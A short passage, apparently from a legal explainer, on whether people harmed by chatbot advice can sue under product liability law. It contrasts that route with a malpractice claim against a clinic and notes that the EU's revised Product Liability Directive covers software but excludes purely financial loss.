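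Product liability suits don't require a court to decide whether a chatbot owes the duties of a doctor, which makes them attractive to people injured by advice. They would help the woman more than the man because her loss is physical, although she would still have to prove that a defect in the chatbot caused it. A malpractice claim against the clinic would probably be simpler. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not for purely financial loss, so a man with a poor annuity would have no claim under it.
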